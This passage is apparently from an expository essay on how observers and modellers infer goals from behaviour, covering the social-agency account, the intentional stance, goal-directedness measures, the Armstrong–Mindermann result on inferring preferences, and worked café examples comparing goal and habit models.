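Perhaps people find their way round obstacles only in familiar surroundings, and long-range planning is a kind of performance. According to an account called social agency, people learn patterns such as "applying to university" or "founding a company" from others, and keep following them because others approve. Patterns that happened to bring success gained prestige, so more people copied them, and over many generations behaviour came to look goal-directed. On this view, a school-leaver who compares universities is doing what people like her do at that age. If the account is right, an animal as clever as a human but less interested in approval would become very good at getting around and finding food, but would never develop a general ability to plan.

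One argument for the account is that some rewards come far too late to strengthen the actions that produce them. If a woman orders a cake that arrives a week later, the argument goes, she must have picked up the practice of ordering from other people. But she could equally have learned from them that bakeries deliver cakes, and then used this belief to get something she wanted. Tolman's experiments with rats showed that reward is not the only way to learn what an action leads to.

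The other main argument is introspective. The account's author looked for long-range planning in his own mind and found only familiar patterns that his current thoughts had set off. But if people can be wrong when they report having a goal, he could also be wrong in reporting that he had none.

The account is most convincing about where planning comes from. Approval evidently helps people with long projects, and many would exercise or save less if their friends took no interest. But a skill learned by imitation can later serve a goal. Children learn to read maps from adults, and a walker who uses a map to get off a mountain before dark is choosing her path by where it leads. Even on this account, people can imagine a job they would love, feel drawn to it and work backwards to the steps they need.

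We can test this with the school-leaver. Suppose the university she has chosen closes the only course she wants. If she is acting out a role, she has little reason to change her application, since the university is as respectable as before. If she wants to study that subject, she should look for it elsewhere, even at places that would impress her friends less.

### What would make Joe read the list?

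The best reply to all these sceptics is that people find new means when the old ones fail. One example from the same debate is a blender. Nobody says it wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people would start to wonder whether it did. *Portia* shows that a fixed rule can also get an animal round an obstacle, so the strongest evidence comes from cases where someone uses a means she has never practised, because of what she has just learned about it.

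Joe, however, has found no new means and hardly uses the ones he has. He could still have a goal. Other goals, such as rest or company, may matter more to him this afternoon. His goal may have changed without his admitting it. *The Life-Goals Framework* observes that people do replace one life goal with another, and may later feel that their past self was a different person. Or he may never have worked out that an hour with the list could be worth more than a week of staring at his books. Each explanation predicts that something different will get him to act.

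| Why Joe has not read the list | What should happen |
|---|---|
| He has other goals that matter more today | He reads it when they are satisfied or when more depends on it |
| His goal has changed | He ignores it even when it costs him nothing, and puts effort into something else |
| He has not worked out that it would help | He uses it once someone explains what is in it |
| He wants the result but has no urge to take this step | He knows it would help and has time, but acts only when a prompt or an immediate reward is present |
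| He is playing the part of an ambitious student | He reads it when others will know, and stops when they won't |

If a friend sits down with Joe and explains the list, his response could not show which explanation is right, because she has given him information, a prompt and an audience at once. She would learn more by telling him privately in March that one subject pays twice as much as another, saying nothing further, and seeing which courses he picks in June. If he chooses the better-paid subject, she could tell him the following year that its salaries have collapsed, and see whether he tries to switch.

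## What should models of agents assume about goals?

Joe's friend could choose between her explanations by changing what Joe knew and seeing what he did next. Researchers who build models of people also have to choose between explanations, but they must state in numbers what each one predicts. They can then calculate how strongly a single action supports the view that someone has a goal. However much behaviour they observe, though, they can't tell without further assumptions whether a person got what she wanted or wanted something else and failed to get it.

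### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do. Someone playing chess against a computer could in principle work out its next move from the physics of its circuits (the physical stance) or from the way its program works (the design stance), but either would take far too long. Instead, she treats the computer as a rational agent, which Dennett calls the intentional stance. She assumes that it wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will make a good move, without first having to find a wish to win inside the machine.

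A model that includes a goal should predict better than a simpler model without one. Predicting well is a low standard if the model isn't compared with an alternative. "The stone wants to reach the ground" correctly predicts that a dropped stone will fall, but the law of gravity predicts this too, and also predicts how fast it will fall.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this demand into a measure. They began with a formula that researchers often use to infer goals from actions, and which allows for mistakes:

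P(action) = e^(*β* × value of that action) ÷ sum of e^(*β* × value) over all available actions.

The number *β* describes how reliably the agent picks the better option. If *β* is 0, the agent chooses at random, and when *β* is large, it picks the best option almost every time.

In their example, a mouse smells cheese either to its left or to its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Suppose that getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The formula fits the mouse best when *β* is about 0.69, because e^0.69 is 2, e^(−0.69) is ½, and

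2 ÷ (2 + ½) = 0.8.

MacDermott and colleagues then compared this model with random guessing by averaging the logarithm of the probability that each gave to what the mouse did. The average was −0.50 for the goal model and −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always ran away from it would score the same, because its behaviour depends just as much on where the cheese is.

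The score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. MacDermott and colleagues measured agents that behaved perfectly in a simulated grid with a cliff along one edge. When the researchers made the target area larger, the agents' scores for the stated goal fell. More ways of behaving would then have done well, so reaching the target was weaker evidence that an agent was trying to reach it.

However, random guessing is a weak alternative to a goal-based explanation. The mouse example is convincing because the cheese changes sides, so a mouse that habitually turned left would find it only half the time. In everyday life, the things people want are often in the same place each time, so a habit could also lead to them.

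### Nineteen mornings out of twenty

Suppose a woman passes two cafés on her way to work and chooses café A on 19 of 20 mornings. A modeller who thinks she prefers A can fit the formula to her choices:

P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*β* × (value of A − value of B))).

This equals 0.95 when *β* times the difference in value is about 2.94. The modeller learns only this product, so he can't tell whether the woman has a strong preference and chooses carelessly or has a weak one and chooses carefully. Another modeller ignores her preferences, counts how often she went to A, and also gets 0.95. The two models predict the twenty-first morning equally well, so her record gives no reason to attribute a preference to her.

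Then A changes its coffee for the worse. Suppose this reverses her modelled preference by the same amount, so that B is now ahead by 2.94. The preference model predicts that she will go to A with a probability of 0.05. The frequency model still predicts 0.95, since it takes no account of the coffee. If she goes to A the next morning, the evidence favours habit by

0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19 to 1.

If she goes to B, that favours preference by the same ratio. This one morning is more informative than the previous twenty because the two models now predict different choices. The modeller still has to combine the ratio with the prior odds. If those were 4 to 1 for preference, a visit to A would change them to 19 to 4 for habit, a probability of about 83%.

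The calculation assumes the customer knows that A has become worse. If she doesn't, the preference model also predicts that she will go to A. The table shows what happens when the modeller is unsure whether she knows.

| Chance that she knows | Preference model's probability of A | Evidence for habit if she goes to A |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.05 | 19 to 1 |
| 90% | 0.14 | 6.8 to 1 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.9 to 1 |
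| 0% | 0.95 | None |

Even a small doubt about what she knows removes most of the evidence. The obvious solution is to let her taste the new coffee, ideally somewhere other than A. A few bad cups at A may weaken the habit itself, and the two models would then make similar predictions again.

The 19 to 1 ratio also depends on the size of the reversal. If the worse coffee only makes A and B equally attractive, the preference model gives a visit to A a probability of 0.5, and the visit favours habit by just 1.9 to 1. She may also like the staff at A, or have grown fond of the place because it is familiar. Gershman and colleagues suggest that people in their map experiment may similarly have expected an agent to keep its old route because it had grown attached to that route.

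### When a script predicts better

The frequency model is the simplest alternative to a model that assumes a goal. A better alternative would describe a routine, such as "wait for the green light, then cross". *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that observers can often use such routines to predict what people will do without working out where those people are going or why.

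One method uses a language model to write many short computer programs that could have produced the moves a person has made so far. It gives more weight to programs that fit those moves, then runs the best ones to predict the next move. It allows for mistakes by giving a small probability to every action a program does not predict. Once it has found a good program, it can make further predictions quickly, whereas methods that infer goals and beliefs usually have to repeat the inference at each step.

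Jha and colleagues asked ten people to act out ten scripts in a simple grid world, and 25 others to predict what these people would do. Programs that modelled behaviour as scripts predicted the moves better than a method that inferred goals and beliefs, and about as well as the human observers. But because the ten people had been told which script to act out, their behaviour was bound to suit these programs. The result shows that the programs can recover a routine, but not how often people follow routines without being told to.

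The programs did better than human observers on repetitive scripts such as "move up if possible, otherwise down". The observers did better when the person was trying to move all the pink blocks to a corner, and also when the person was patrolling the grid clockwise, which is a routine. Jha and colleagues' method again did best overall when they tested it on simulated household chores carried out by language models, but its predictions became much worse when they forced each program into a fixed set of states and transitions. They suggest that methods that infer goals may suit such situations better.

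A program can contain a goal, so behaviour can be both scripted and goal-directed. A program that follows the instruction "Find the nearest pink block that is not in the corner and take it there" represents an outcome and uses it to choose each move. A program that follows "Go left four times, then down twice" might make the same moves, but it will fail if someone rearranges the blocks.

### Wants and mistakes

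Suppose the customer knows that A has become worse and keeps going there every morning. It seems natural to say that she wants good coffee and that habit is taking her to the wrong café. But her behaviour fits other explanations just as well:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Good coffee, so B | She usually gets what she wants, but not when an old routine takes over |
| To do exactly what she does each morning | Perfectly |
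| The opposite of what she does each morning | As badly as possible |
| Nothing in particular | She goes to A whatever she wants |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They describe a person as a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns what she wants into behaviour and includes her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, *p*(*R*). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour.

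Watching her for longer does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so even a perfect café test would not rule out any of the four explanations. The test can rule out a particular model of her preferences, such as one in which worse coffee makes a café less attractive, but not the possibility that she likes bad coffee.

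Armstrong and Mindermann argue that scientists' usual way of choosing among explanations, which is to pick the simplest, fails here too. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour. Turning a description of the behaviour into the second explanation takes only a short extra instruction, "she wants to do this", and the third and fourth are almost as easy to construct. The first requires much more, because it has to specify which parts of her behaviour are mistakes. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of someone's preferences would have to include many such details.

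The claim that sensible explanations are more complex is a conjecture, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge, and simplicity depends somewhat on the programming language. But even if they are wrong, a related problem remains. We can take any sensible explanation, reverse everything the person wants, and reverse the planner so that it aims for the worst outcome. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same, and the description is hardly longer. We therefore cannot use simplicity to determine whether she wants good coffee or hates it.

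### What assumptions can add

People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions because they concern what counts as a reasonable want or a reasonable way to pursue it.

The noisy-choice formula assumes that people make random mistakes but choose the better option more often than not. This rules out the customer who always does the opposite of what she wants, but it goes wrong when people repeat the same mistake. If the customer goes to A every morning out of habit, the formula counts each visit as further evidence that she likes the place. Owain Evans and colleagues therefore built specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, into their models and inferred a person's biases and preferences together, though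 this works only for biases the modeller has thought of.

Another approach is to study the mistakes people make when their goals are already known. A researcher could pay the customer to reach a target on a screen, measure how often a practised response causes her to make a mistake, and use the result to interpret what she does in the mornings. This assumes that she makes similar mistakes in both settings.

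Asking the customer what she wants would be easier, and her answer is useful evidence, but Armstrong and Mindermann warn against treating it as final. People's reports of their values can change with the order of the questions, and people often fail to notice their own biases. Cultures also differ in how they explain the same behaviour, as a comparison of Americans and Indians found. An observer who relies on such judgements adopts the assumptions of particular people.

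These remedies do not refute the theorem, since each relies on something besides the behaviour. For many purposes this is not a serious problem, because common sense rules out the idea that the customer has been trying to have a bad breakfast for years. The theorem matters most when a modeller or a machine lacks such common sense.

### Machines that learn what people want

Some AI researchers hope to build systems that serve people by inferring their preferences from their behaviour, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. If such a system assumes that people choose well, it will mistake their failures for preferences. An assistant that watched the customer might order from A every morning, even if it predicted her behaviour perfectly.

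Predictive accuracy is therefore a sufficient test of a model for some purposes but not for others. A café owner deciding how much milk to buy only needs to predict how many customers will come. An assistant that acts for the customer has to know which of her visits to repeat and which to help her avoid. It can't learn this from predictive accuracy, because all the explanations in the table predict the same visits.

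Armstrong and Mindermann also consider how much could go wrong. If a system makes no assumptions about how people choose, then whatever it does, there is some possible set of human wants for which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss. Suppose the assistant must choose between cafés A and B, and the right one is worth 1 to the customer and the wrong one −1. The wrong choice leaves her 2 worse off than the right one. If the assistant always orders from A, it risks that full loss. If it tosses a coin, her average loss is 1 whichever café she prefers, and no other policy can guarantee a smaller average loss.

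Machines may still be able to learn what people want, but their designers have to supply some assumptions about human error. If those assumptions are wrong, a machine may become more confident in the wrong answer as it collects more data.

### Does a goal depend on who is looking?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, the philosophers Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude, more sceptically, that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A measurement such as MacDermott's shows how well a model chosen by the researcher fits a system.

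One of their arguments concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, something yellow, or an end to its hunger. The customer might want A's coffee, any coffee, or ten minutes before work. Each description fits what she has done so far, and the list is endless. MacDermott and colleagues agree that the choice of variables matters a great deal. If the "outcome" is simply the agent's own action, their measure gives the highest score to anything that behaves predictably.

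In another example, the mouse searches a grid with no cheese. Nothing it does affects whether it gets any, so it scores zero however hungry it is. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a low score may reflect only a lack of evidence.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can avoid these problems by looking inside the system. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to identify the task from a network's weights. The program did no better than chance. They suggest that networks can achieve the same goal in so many ways that it leaves no common trace in the weights. This is weak evidence, because they tested only one kind of program on one kind of network, and they concede that the program may have been unsuited to the job.

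Samengo (2017) argues in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* that observers also decide where an agent begins and ends. She uses the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's imaginary demon, which controls a door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules pass only from right to left, until all the gas is on the left. An observer who ignores the demon could say that the gas wants to shrink, and would predict its behaviour well. If the demon takes weekends off, the prediction fails two days a week. The observer must then accept the errors or use a more complicated model, so attributing a goal is a compromise between simplicity and accuracy.

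Samengo counts any process that brings many starting points to a few end points as goal-directed. By this standard, a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl has a goal, the result Nagel was trying to avoid. Her account describes when it is convenient to talk about goals, but not how a person differs from a marble.

The observer's choices affect the answer, but they don't make every answer equally good. Once a modeller asks whether the customer's choice depends on the quality of the coffee, and specifies a rival model, the customer's behaviour can prove her wrong. Different descriptions of a goal also lead to different predictions. If A runs out of coffee but still has tables, someone who wants ten quiet minutes should stay and someone who wants coffee should leave. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers make their assumptions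 clear.

### What a goal model can express

A modeller also has to decide what form a goal can take. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes goals as representations that guide behaviour rationally and that combine with one another and with what the person knows. For example, someone who wants to run a marathon and avoid injury will increase her distances gradually. If she learns that stretching prevents injuries, she will start to stretch.

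Combining goals is different from combining behaviours. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that knows the best route to a large piece of cheese that passes a small blue piece, and another that passes a small pink piece. If the rat averaged the two routes, it might walk straight to the large piece and miss both small ones. If it combined the goals, it would work out a new route to all three. Researchers can therefore also look for a goal by asking a person for two familiar outcomes at once and seeing whether she finds a route she has never practised.

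Abel and Ho borrow a distinction from linguistics between the form of a goal and its meaning. In reinforcement learning, the usual form is a set of numbers called rewards, one for each action in each situation. The meaning is the ranking of possible ways to behave that these rewards produce. Different rewards can have the same meaning, just as doubling the value of every café would leave the customer's preferences unchanged. Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that some goals cannot take this form, because rewards that depend only on the present situation cannot express every preference between ways of behaving.

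A small example shows why. Suppose the customer likes variety, so she wants to go to one café on weekdays and the other at weekends, and doesn't mind which way round. Let *w*A and *w*B be the rewards for each café on weekdays, and *e*A and *e*B the rewards at weekends. The two plans she likes are worth

*w*A + *e*B and *w*B + *e*A.

The two plans she dislikes, which use the same café all week, are worth

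*w*A + *e*A and *w*B + *e*B.

Whatever numbers we choose, each pair adds up to the same total, so the plans she likes cannot both be worth more than the plans she dislikes.

This can lead a modeller to a wrong prediction. If she sees the customer go to A on weekdays and B at weekends, she may conclude that the customer's preference depends on the day. If A then stops opening on weekdays, she will expect the customer to keep going to B at weekends, but a customer who wants variety will now go to A then. The modeller might attribute this to error or habit, although the customer was pursuing a goal that the model could not represent.

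The form of a goal can also affect how easily people act on it. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" mean almost the same, but the second is easier to plan for, because a person can start with one dish instead of thinking of all the restaurants she should avoid.

### Where the goals come from

Most of these models take the goal as given. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, complain that theories of learning generally do the same. They argue that a goal affects what people notice, which actions they consider and what they find rewarding. Two skiers on the same slope may notice different things because one is looking for her friends and the other for the next gate in a race.

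They propose that people choose goals much as they choose actions, by estimating the value of each one. Several things can contribute to the estimate. People tend to return to tasks at which they have succeeded. They can also predict the value of a goal they have never pursued, as when a student expects a good salary from becoming a doctor. They can copy the goals of people around them. They often prefer tasks on which they are making progress, and move to harder ones as they improve. Sometimes people take up a goal for no particular reason. For example, children who had fetched things efficiently when asked to do so added unnecessary steps, such as following a pattern on the floor, when asked to do it as a game.

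Molinaro and Collins admit that the proposal is somewhat circular, because goals determine what counts as a reward and past rewards determine which goals people choose. They think this circularity might be a real feature of the mind and could help to explain how interests develop and why addictions persist. A person might also select a goal out of habit, as the driver did if the junction revived her goal of getting to work.

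A model with fixed preferences will misread some of this behaviour. The noisy-choice formula treats the customer's one visit to B as a mistake, but she may have gone to see what it was like or because a colleague suggested it. After A changes its coffee, she might return once out of curiosity, and the modeller would count that visit as strong evidence of habit. Curiosity would be a less plausible explanation for a second and third visit.

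### Choosing a model

The best model depends on what the modeller wants to predict and on what has changed since she collected her data.

| Model | Conditions that favour it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The person responds to news about an outcome, or finds a new route when the old one is closed | She knows that the outcome is worse, has no other reason to want it, and carries on |
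| Habit | She has often done the same thing in the same place, and is hurried or distracted | Her behaviour follows the outcome although the cue stays the same |
| Dynamical | The question is how a movement unfolds, and measurable quantities such as speed and distance explain its form | She goes somewhere else although her body and surroundings have not changed |
| Mixed | She responds to the outcome on some occasions and not on others, and the modeller can say which | It predicts new behaviour no better than a simpler model |

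These models can explain different parts of the same morning. A preference may explain why the customer goes out for coffee, a habit may explain why she turns towards A, and a steering model may explain how she gets round the people on the pavement.

A mixed model needs particular care, because it can fit almost anything. Suppose that in the 20 mornings after the change, the customer goes to A eight times. Neither 0.95 nor 0.05 is close to this. If habit controls a share *h* of her mornings and preference the rest, then

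0.95*h* + 0.05(1 − *h*) = 0.4,

which makes *h* about 0.39. But a weak preference for B would also send her to A on 40% of mornings, without any habit. The total therefore gives no reason to prefer the mixture.

The details of the record might show whether being late affects her choice. Suppose she was late on ten of the 20 mornings and went to café A on seven of them, but on only one of the other ten. A model with separate rates for late and ordinary mornings makes this record about 60 times as probable as a model with a single rate of 0.4. But the two-rate model has an extra number to adjust, and the modeller chose both rates after seeing the record, so they should be checked against the next 20 mornings. The modeller should also find out where the cafés are. If A is quicker to reach than B, someone who wanted to get to work on time would go there when late.
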